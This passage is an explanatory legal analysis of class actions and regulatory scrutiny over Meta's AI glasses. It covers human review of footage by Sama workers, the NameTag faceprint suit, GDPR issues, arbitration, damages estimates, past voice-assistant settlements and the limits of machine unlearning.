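Sama's employees watched the footage, so a plaintiff suing Sama would not first have to show that Meta is responsible for what they did. Plaintiffs can also get documents more easily from a defendant than from an outsider. But Sama is now in liquidation and may have little money to pay plaintiffs. The August complaint in Bartone names only Meta and Luxottica as defendants, even though one of its lead lawyers, Thomas Loeser, had sued Sama in Beltran.

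A federal judge can consolidate lawsuits that raise a common question, so that the lawyers argue it once. Judge Chen's order on lead counsel suggests that the suits here were consolidated, because a judge seldom needs to choose between rival teams in a single suit. *US litigation over privacy of Meta AI glasses gets lead plaintiff counsel* (Swift, 2026) reported the order on Friday 17 July. The Daily Journal dates the order to the following Sunday, which must be a mistake. It also says Lowey Dannenberg led the losing bid.

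Coverage of the order does not list the suits that Chen combined with Bartone. Beltran is a likely candidate because of Loeser's role, and so are the other suits in the same district. The *Tim Burman vs Meta Platforms* complaint (2026) shows that Tina Wolfson, another of the lead lawyers, also represents Burman, but a federal judge cannot consolidate his case while it is still in state court. Meta or Luxottica would first have to move it to federal court, which the Class Action Fairness Act often allows.

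### More than 70 plaintiffs and 230 pages

On 18 September, the Los Angeles Times reported that more than 70 people were suing Meta over intimate images from the glasses. Six days later, Sellers described a 230-page complaint that combined wiretap and product-defect claims. The two reports almost certainly describe the same lawsuit, because The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) gives both figures for one case in a Northern California federal court.

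That filing is probably the August complaint in Bartone, although none of these reports links the two. The plaintiffs in both include people who bought the glasses and people whom the glasses recorded. Law360 describes the August plaintiffs as "dozens of consumers". The March version of Bartone was already 180 pages and included a product-defect claim, so a version that added bystanders and more wiretap claims could easily reach 230 pages.

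The number of plaintiffs is also plausible. The March suits had at least 44 named plaintiffs in total, counting one each for Stearns and Tejada. If the lead lawyers kept most of them and added bystanders from several states, the total could have passed 70.

The main evidence against this is that reporters presented the September suit as new. MediaPost mentioned it among "a handful of lawsuits" over the glasses, which suggests it is separate. But Fortune also called the August complaint "a new lawsuit", so the word "new" is weak evidence.

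According to The News International, the 70-plus plaintiffs want the court to stop Meta from deploying biometric tools through the glasses. Coverage of the August complaint did not mention this request. If they filed the August complaint, Bartone is also partly an attempt to block face recognition before Meta releases it. If they filed a separate suit, Chen would probably handle it with the others anyway.

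### The faceprint suit

News of the face recognition case came a week before the Los Angeles Times article. Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and Jeremy Wahl of California, along with their children, sued Meta in federal court in Illinois. They allege that Meta took faceprints from photos on Facebook and Instagram to develop NameTag, an unreleased face recognition system for the glasses. They also object to Meta's use of such photos to train the image generators Emu and Muse Image.

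A faceprint is a list of numbers that software calculates from a face. Developers train the software to produce similar lists for two photos of the same person and different lists for two people. Real faceprints often have 128 or 512 numbers, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the software produces these:

- a stored photo of Ana: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- a new photo of Ana: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- a photo of Ben: (0, 0.6, 0.8)

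A common way to compare two faceprints of this kind is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. The two photos of Ana score

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96,

while Ana's stored photo and Ben's score only 0.48. If the developer has set the threshold for a match at 0.7, the software recognizes Ana and rejects Ben.

In June, WIRED found inactive code for NameTag in the Meta AI app, which people have downloaded more than 50 million times. According to The A.V. Club's summary of WIRED's reporting, the software would apparently turn a face captured by the glasses into a faceprint and check it against others stored on the wearer's phone, in a database that can receive updates from Meta.

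The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a private company to do two things before it collects a person's biometric identifier: tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A parent can sign for a child. The Act covers scans of "face geometry" but not ordinary photographs. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge in Illinois accepted that a face template made from a photograph could still be covered.

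People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a 14-year-old's thumbprint, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Lawmakers limited the damages in 2024 by allowing one recovery per person when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. A class of 100,000 people could still seek at least $100 million.

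Meta has faced similar claims before. It settled an Illinois class action over Facebook's photo-tagging feature for $650 million in 2020 and later a Texas case for $1.4 billion. In 2021 it said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people.

Meta calls the new suit meritless. The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) reports Meta's reply that NameTag has not reached consumers. The Illinois rule applies when a company collects a faceprint, even if it never releases a product, so this reply is not a complete defense. The plaintiffs will find it harder to show that Meta made faceprints from their photos, because code for comparing faces does not show where Meta got the faces it tested the system on.

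The claim about image generators is weaker under the Illinois law because a model can learn to draw convincing faces without storing a faceprint for each person in its training photos. That may be why the plaintiffs also rely on California's rules against using someone's likeness without permission. Wahl and his daughter need those rules anyway, since they live outside Illinois.

On the facts known so far, the Illinois law would not help bystanders filmed by the glasses much. Software can find and blur a face without identifying the person. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by a man without a Facebook account whose friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook had calculated a "face signature" from the photos to look for a match, but the court found that the signature could not identify him. Meta could make the same argument about a stranger whom NameTag fails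 to recognize.

### What regulators have done

As of early December 2026, no data protection authority appears to have published a finding or penalty over the human review of glasses footage. Much of what news reports describe as official action is a preliminary inquiry or a request from a campaign group.

MediaPost reported in March that the Swedish newspapers' story had led to an investigation by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office. It added that the investigation had led to the Bartone suit, which is very unlikely, because Bartone and Canu sued in California five days after the story appeared and did not need a British regulator to do so. The investigation also may not have been formal, since regulators often start with a letter asking for information.

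Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission normally leads on complaints about it from all EU member states. Its best-known intervention over the glasses is still its September 2021 complaint, made with the Italian regulator, about the recording light on Ray-Ban Stories. The commission was concerned about covert filming rather than AI, and it asked Facebook to demonstrate that the light worked and to run a public information campaign.

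Although Swedish newspapers broke the story, Sweden's privacy authority, IMY, would usually pass a complaint about Meta to Ireland's regulator. In an emergency, IMY could act alone for up to three months. Norway's regulator did this in 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta from using people's behavior to target advertising and fined the company daily for not complying. European regulators then extended the ban beyond Norway.

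HateAid, a German digital rights group, filed a criminal complaint in August against Meta, Ray-Ban and several retailers over covert recording, according to OECD's *German Rights Group Files Criminal Complaint Over Meta AI Glasses' Privacy Violations* (2026), a short AI-generated summary. Anyone in Germany can file a criminal complaint, which asks prosecutors to investigate and is not a charge. The complaint may include the retailers because Germany bans the sale of everyday objects that disguise a camera or microphone intended for secret recording. The authorities used that ban against a talking doll called Cayla in 2017. Meta can point out that its glasses have a visible light, at least for gallery captures.

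Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 applies to companies that handle personal data in Kenya, so the country's data commissioner had authority over Sama even when the people in the footage lived abroad. But the maximum administrative fine is 5 million shillings, about $39,000, or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The commissioner's power to demand records may be more useful than the fine, particularly while Sama is winding down.

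In the US, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission and state authorities in February to investigate Meta's plans for face recognition. In April it joined a coalition of more than 70 organizations, led by the American Civil Liberties Union, that urged Meta to abandon those plans. Neither step is a government inquiry, and both concern a feature that Meta has not released.

### How European law frames the question

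The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives bystanders a better starting position than California law. A company needs a legal basis to handle anyone's personal data, and a recognizable face is personal data. Under the GDPR, the passer-by outside the church, whose claim in California is weak, could still ask what legal basis Meta has for using her picture. She would have to show some harm to get compensation.

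The GDPR puts most of the responsibility on the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's instructions. Meta is the controller for reviewing and training, since it decides to do both, and it could not avoid responsibility by outsourcing the work. Sama was its processor if it followed Meta's instructions.

The wearer's legal position is less clear. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, which should cover someone filming a birthday party. But the EU's Court of Justice interpreted that exemption narrowly in *Ryneš* (2014), where a man's home security camera also filmed the street. A wearer who records in public all day might therefore also be a controller.

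That would not make the wearer responsible for Meta's AI. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. Similarly, a wearer might share responsibility for sending a photo to the assistant, while Meta alone would have to justify training on it. The Bartone plaintiffs also distinguish filming from Meta's later use of the footage.

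Meta could try to justify training on two main grounds, consent and "legitimate interests". A wearer cannot consent on behalf of everyone in the room. To rely on legitimate interests, Meta must show that it has a lawful aim, that it needs the data to achieve it, and that the interests of the people affected do not outweigh its own.

Meta has had some success with the second argument. In May 2025, the Irish regulator let it start training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Meta made changes, including a simpler objection form. Two days later, a court in Cologne refused to stop the training. The glasses are a harder case because people chose to make those posts public and could object beforehand, whereas someone in the background of a photo taken for the assistant usually doesn't know the photo exists.

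Using intimate footage is even harder to justify, because the GDPR generally forbids using data about a person's health or sex life without explicit consent or another specific exception. Legitimate interests are not enough. In *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item can bring the whole set under the ban. If the annotators' accounts are accurate, Meta would have to explain how it separates intimate footage from other footage before anyone uses either.

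A more recent case from Sweden concerned wearable cameras. IMY had fined Stockholm's public transport company, partly for telling passengers too little about its ticket inspectors' body cameras. In December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that such a camera collects data directly from the people it films, so they must receive information when they are filmed. A short notice can give the essentials if the rest is easy to find. Meta's newer glasses give bystanders no signal during AI use, which seems difficult to reconcile with that ruling. Meta could argue that a wearer asking about a menu is not in the same position as a transport company policing its passengers.

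EU law also restricts sending the footage to Kenya. A company can send personal data from the EU without extra safeguards to a country whose protections the European Commission has judged adequate. Kenya did not have that status when the Swedish investigation appeared, although the Commission had opened talks about it in 2024. Meta would therefore need a safeguard, most likely a standard contract binding Sama to European rules, and would have to check that Kenyan law allowed Sama to comply with it.

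Letting someone abroad view the files counts as a transfer, even if the files stay on a server in Europe. In May 2025, the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data without adequate guarantees. A similar case against Meta would first need evidence that European footage reached Nairobi. When the Swedish reporters asked, Meta did not clarify whether it had.

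## What stands between the plaintiffs and a remedy

Bartone is still at an early stage. Coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no ruling on whether any of the claims is valid, no certified class and no trial date. Earlier cases over voice assistants took about six years and ended in settlements that paid people a few dollars each.

A defendant normally has 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, which would have given Meta and Luxottica until 14 September. In large class actions the parties usually agree on a longer schedule, and no coverage from October to early December describes a response from either company. In early October, attorneys at Barnes & Thornburg called Bartone a "consolidated suit" in Law360, which suggests that Judge Chen has combined it with at least some of the other March cases.

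Another proposed class action in the same district suggests how quickly Bartone might move. In *Roiz et al. v. California Physicians Service et al* (2026), Judge William Orrick heard arguments about dismissal on 5 August 2026 and set 16 December 2027 as the deadline for asking him to certify a class. At that pace, a dismissal hearing in Bartone in early 2027 would be followed by a motion to certify a class in mid-2028.

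### Whose footage did the workers see?

A federal court can hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. Buyers can meet this requirement fairly easily by saying they overpaid. Wearers and bystanders have more difficulty, because their injury is a loss of privacy and they mostly don't know what happened to their recordings.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals, but had sent misleading reports about only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The US Supreme Court allowed those 1,853 people to recover damages and rejected the others' claims, because an error that sat unseen in a file had not harmed them. Meta could make the same argument about a photo that reached its servers but that no person opened. The plaintiffs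 can answer that secretly recording someone in a bedroom is an injury even if nobody watches the recording.

Recent rulings have made privacy claims harder to bring when the data is mundane. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit found that a woman had no standing to sue over Microsoft software that recorded her clicks on a pet-supply website. Courts have since continued to ask for facts showing a "highly offensive" disclosure, according to Inside Class Actions. Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit* reports that a California judge threw out a case because the drivers had not shown that Meta received any personal or embarrassing information about them.

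The intimate clips in the Swedish investigation would easily pass that test, but they may not belong to any of the plaintiffs. In the March complaint, Clarkson Law Firm writes that Bartone's recordings showed "private settings and personal activities" but does not describe any specific recording.

People who sued Apple over its voice assistant, Siri, had the same problem. They relied heavily on a 2019 Guardian report that contractors had heard private conversations, and in February 2021 Judge Jeffrey White dismissed their case because they had not plausibly alleged that Apple had recorded *their* conversations. After they added detail about when Siri had activated by mistake and about advertisements that seemed to reflect what they had said, he let most of the case continue in September 2021. The Bartone plaintiffs could search their voice logs for private conversations, although a log shows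 only that Meta stored a recording, not that anyone listened to it.

Meta is already making this argument in an Illinois case over Facebook and Instagram photos, probably the faceprint suit. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta says the plaintiffs cannot show that their own photos trained its AI.

The plaintiffs must separately show standing to seek an injunction, a court order to change a practice. That may be hard because someone who now knows about the human review is unlikely to be fooled again. But in *Davidson v. Kimberly-Clark* (2018), the Ninth Circuit let a deceived customer seek an injunction because she wanted to buy the product again and could not trust its label. Bartone's lawyers closely follow that ruling when they write that she wants to buy the glasses again if the privacy promises become true.

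### The arbitration clause

Many wearers may have given up the right to join a class action. Meta's supplemental terms of service for its hardware (Meta, 2025) require people to bring any claim about "the purchase or personal use" of its products in individual arbitration, a private process with no jury and very little chance of appeal. Meta says these products include the Meta AI app and all the Ray-Ban and Oakley models in the case.

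A person can opt out of arbitration by writing to Meta within 30 days of first accepting the terms, and can also go to small claims court. If Meta invokes the arbitration clause, Judge Chen rather than an arbitrator would decide whether it is enforceable. Meta has a reason to invoke it early, because under *Morgan v. Sundance* (2022) a company can lose its right to arbitrate by first defending the case in court.

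The clause affects each group differently:

| Person | Did they agree to arbitrate? |
|---|---|
| Bartone, who bought on Meta's website | Probably twice, when she bought the glasses and when she set them up, unless she opted out |
| Canu, who bought at Sunglass Hut | Probably once, if he set up the glasses himself |
| A guest who borrows a pair | Probably not |
| A bystander | No, unless they also own a Meta device |

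Bartone's extra agreement comes from Meta's *Terms and Conditions of Sale (United States and Canada)*, which apply only to purchases through its website. Meta makes the owner of the glasses responsible for the consent of other users, such as the guest, to its terms. That may give Meta a complaint against the owner, but one adult usually cannot sign away another's right to sue.

The last row is less certain than it looks, because the supplemental terms also cover Meta's virtual reality headsets and don't specify whose use of the products a dispute must concern. Meta could argue that a bystander who owns a headset has agreed to arbitrate a claim about a stranger's glasses, though a court would probably find that absurd. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, citing the terms of a Disney+ trial subscription in a lawsuit over a death at a restaurant, but dropped it after public criticism.

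Adding bystanders therefore gives the plaintiffs a group that Meta will struggle to send to arbitration. The lawyers could also pick named plaintiffs from the buyers who opted out of arbitration, but the many who didn't opt out would still be bound by it.

Luxottica may not be able to use Meta's arbitration clause. Meta extends the clause to its "affiliates and agents", and Luxottica belongs to a different company. In *Kramer v. Toyota* (2013), the Ninth Circuit refused to let Toyota rely on arbitration clauses in contracts between car buyers and dealers.

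Some requests could stay in court even for people bound by the arbitration clause. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot completely remove the right to seek an injunction that protects the public. An order for corrective advertising might qualify. Under Meta's terms, a court would hear such a request after everything else had been arbitrated.

Individual arbitration would also be slow if thousands of people tried it. When 25 or more people with coordinated lawyers bring similar claims, Meta's terms allow 50 cases in the first stage, up to 50 in the second and 100 in each later one. Suppose 10,000 wearers filed claims and none settled. They would need

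2 + (10,000 − 100) ÷ 100 = 101 stages.

At six months per stage, the last wearers would wait about 50 years. Meta's terms require mediation after each of the first two stages, so most cases would probably settle long before then, but the threat of delay favors Meta. In *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024), the Ninth Circuit struck down a different system for handling mass claims as unfair to consumers. Wearers would cite that decision, and Meta would point out that its system gives each early claimant a separate arbitrator.

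Under the same document, wearers agree to cover Meta's losses from claims connected with their use of the glasses or with content they transmit. If a bystander sued Meta over a photo sent to the assistant, Meta could in theory ask the wearer to pay. California law voids a promise to cover someone's future acts if that person knows they are unlawful when committing them, and a company would be foolish to bill its own customers this way. Still, a wearer who reads the clause might hesitate to help a bystander find a recording.

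### Surviving a motion to dismiss

The food bank case is the most useful recent warning for the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed it without waiting for evidence. She found that those plaintiffs had consented by continuing to use Facebook and Instagram, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026).

Meta can make the same argument against wearers, though its terms may not describe human review clearly. It might even make the argument against bystanders who have Facebook accounts, but it would have to show that they agreed to have their images collected through someone else's glasses.

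California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs recover what they paid (restitution) but not damages. Under *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), a federal court will not order restitution if damages under another law would be an adequate remedy. Chen could therefore dismiss the buyers' request for restitution and let their fraud claims proceed.

A mixed ruling seems most likely. The claims differ so much that a single argument is unlikely to defeat them all. A judge who found the personal details too sparse would probably let the plaintiffs amend their complaint again, as White did in the Siri case.

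### Who belongs in the class?

To certify a class for damages, Chen would have to find that the questions common to its members matter more than the questions about each individual. The buyers have the best chance because Meta published the same privacy page for everyone, though someone who bought the glasses in a shop may never have seen it.

The plaintiffs could easily define the wearers' class too broadly. The plaintiffs in the food bank case proposed a class of everyone in the US who had used the websites in the previous year. Beeler rejected it because many visitors would not have transmitted the information at issue, according to Inside Class Actions. A class of everyone who has worn the glasses would have the same flaw, because some people only take gallery captures. A class of people whose accounts sent images to the assistant would be narrower, and Meta should be able to count them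 from its logs.

A ruling reported in Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* is more encouraging for the plaintiffs. A California federal judge certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information from healthcare providers' websites, and rejected Meta's argument that individual questions predominated. The glasses case may involve more variation, because one wearer's recordings can range from a menu to a medical appointment.

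Meta's own terms may help the plaintiffs pursue a nationwide class. Such classes often fail because consumer law differs between states, but Meta's supplemental terms apply California law to "any claim". Wearers from New York or New Jersey could cite that clause to argue for California's stronger rules. The same document requires arbitration, though, so they would have to explain why the California-law clause is binding but the arbitration clause is not.

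Bystanders have no such contract and, as a class, would be the hardest to identify.

### What Meta's records could prove

If the case reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, the plaintiffs will need to connect several sets of records. Upload logs could show which account sent an image. Annotation records could show whether the image went to Sama and who opened it. Lists of training data could show whether the image, or a label made from it, was used to train a particular model.

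The evidence linking images and recordings to particular wearers may already be incomplete. If Meta removed the account number before sending an image to Sama, that protected the wearer's identity but made it harder to prove whose image it was. Meta also deletes most voice recordings after a year. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but any recordings Meta deleted before then are probably gone.

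Even good records may not settle every technical question. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that a California judge refused to end a case because the parties still disputed whether Meta had obtained a woman's voice recordings in a form that could identify her. The Bartone plaintiffs could face a similar argument over blurred images.

### Two measures of the money at stake

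The plaintiffs originally asked for compensatory and punitive damages, restitution, Meta's profits, changes to its practices and corrective advertising, according to ClaimDepot's *Meta AI glasses lawsuit alleges private footage secretly sent to overseas workers*. How much Meta could owe depends mainly on whether the wiretap claims succeed.

Buyers would measure their loss as the part of the price they paid for privacy they did not receive. The second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses started at $379. If the promises added 10% to that price, each buyer overpaid by

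0.10 × $379 = $37.90.

The 10% is invented. In a real case, economists might estimate the percentage by asking shoppers to choose between products with different prices and privacy features.

The wiretap laws set minimum sums that do not depend on the price of the glasses. Section 637.2 of the California Penal Code allows $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater, and the plaintiff does not have to prove actual damages. Under section 2520 of the federal Wiretap Act, a court may award the plaintiff's losses plus the violator's profits, or statutory damages if those are greater. Statutory damages are $10,000 or $100 for each day of violation, whichever is greater.

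No court has defined a class, so the class sizes in this table are invented. It assumes one pair and one violation per person.

| Invented class size | Overpayment | CIPA | Wiretap Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people | $379,000 | $50 million | $100 million |
| 1 million people | $37.9 million | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 5 million people | $189.5 million | $25 billion | $50 billion |

The CIPA sum is about 132 times the overpayment, and the federal sum about 264 times. A million buyers who overpaid would be owed the same total as 7,580 people with valid CIPA claims. A small wiretap class could therefore put more pressure on Meta to settle than a very large class of buyers.

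Courts have several ways to keep such totals down. The Wiretap Act provides that a court "may" award damages, and several appeals courts have read this as allowing a judge to award either the full statutory sum or nothing. That discretion can also keep a court from certifying a class for damages. In *Campbell v. Facebook* (2016), a case about the scanning of private messages, a judge in the same district certified a class that could seek an injunction but not damages, because she was concerned that the court would have to decide person by person whether a statutory award was appropriate.

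The Constitution may also limit the total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury had found that a company made 1,850,440 unlawful robocalls, and damages of $500 per call came to about $925 million. The Ninth Circuit held that a combined award can violate due process if it is wildly out of proportion to the offense, even when each $500 is lawful, and sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether this one did. An award of $10 billion because the glasses picked up some background speech would raise the same objection, though an award for showing bedroom footage to strangers would be easier to defend.

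### What earlier cases paid

Four earlier cases involved companies whose staff or contractors could hear or watch recordings from people's homes.

| Case | Main allegation | Sum | Payment per person | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri | Siri recorded people after accidental activations, and Apple shared recordings with contractors | $95 million | Up to $20 per device; about $8 in practice | Apple made audio review opt-in and moved it to its own staff |
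| Google Assistant | Much the same | $68 million | Estimated at $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for others | Google made audio review opt-in |
| Amazon's Alexa | Amazon kept children's recordings too long and did not fully honor deletion requests | $25 million penalty | None | Amazon had to delete inactive child accounts and stop improving products with data people had asked it to delete |
| Amazon's Ring cameras | Workers could watch private videos, and Ring used videos to train algorithms without proper consent | $5.8 million | About $48 on average | Ring had to delete older videos and what it had built from them, and restrict human review |

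Apple and Google settled with private plaintiffs and denied wrongdoing. Both had changed their review programs in 2019, years before they agreed to pay, so news reports and public anger probably did more than the lawsuits to change their practices. Meta was still defending human review in April, two months after the Swedish investigation.

Wiretap claims can also settle for a small fraction of the possible damages. Apple settled the Siri case for about 6% of the $1.5 billion that the plaintiffs' lawyers had estimated it might owe if it lost at trial. The proposed payments in the Google case would give more to people who bought a device than to people who were only recorded by one. A similar split in Bartone would give bystanders the least money, although some of them may have suffered the worst invasions of privacy.

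Legal fees reduce the payments further. In the $59.5 million settlement over the period-tracking app Flo's sharing of data with Google, the lawyers asked for $19 million. The judge cut their request by 5% and said they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets", according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*. That leaves the users about $41 million before other costs.

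The Ring case is the closest match to the glasses case. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Ring had once given every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, access to customers' videos. One employee watched thousands of recordings from the cameras of at least 81 women, in places like bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring had mentioned in its terms that it could use recordings to improve its products, but the FTC did not accept this as adequate consent for human review and training. In 2024, the FTC sent $5.6 million to 117,044 Ring customers.

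The FTC had stronger facts in Ring than the Bartone plaintiffs have so far, because it could name a number of victims and describe an employee who spied on them for his own purposes. But the case shows that a regulator can treat small-print disclosure as inadequate when the recordings come from inside people's homes.

### Deleting what a model has learned

If the plaintiffs won an order to delete their data, Meta could fairly easily erase the photos and labels from its storage. Removing their effect on a model it had already trained would be harder, because that effect is mixed with the effects of millions of other examples and there is no simple way to subtract one photo's share.

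The most reliable solution is to delete the model and train a new one without the disputed data, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed a cheaper method that the developer must set up before training. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To remove one person's photo, the developer retrains only the model that used it.

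This works best when few people ask. With 20 equal shards and deletion requests spread at random, the share of the models that need retraining after *n* requests is, on average,

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That is 5% for one photo, about 40% for ten and over 99% for 100. A class action could require deleting millions of photos, which would force the developer to start almost from scratch.

Other methods, which researchers call approximate unlearning, try to change the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the deleted examples. One way is to reverse ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to *increase* the loss on those examples, while continuing to train on others so that the model keeps its general abilities.

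Tests on language models suggest that much of the targeted information often survives unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose when the unlearning method also tried to preserve general ability. Compressing the models to four bits per parameter raised the figure to 83%, because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often undid it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), models retrained on some of the supposedly forgotten facts recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts.

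Those experiments tested written facts, not photos. A vision system that has learned to recognize kettles probably retains very little about one particular kitchen, so the stored photo is a greater risk to the person who lives there than the model is. The better argument for deleting the model is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use.

The FTC used that approach against Everalbum, a photo storage app. It alleged that the company had misled people about face recognition, kept photos after users deactivated their accounts and used customers' photos to develop its own technology. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, but imposed no fine. The order against Ring similarly required it to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

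Private plaintiffs have usually won less. Apple had to confirm that it had deleted Siri recordings from before October 2019. In a $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated copies of books but not its models. ClaimDepot's list of the Bartone plaintiffs' original demands does not mention deleting a model.

If the plaintiffs do ask for deletion, the size of the model will matter. A court could reasonably order Meta to delete a small object detector trained mostly on footage from the glasses, but it would be much less willing to do so for a general model if the footage was only a small part of its training data, especially if millions of people use it. The plaintiffs would also need Meta's training records to show which models used the footage, and whether Meta had since used those models to train newer ones.
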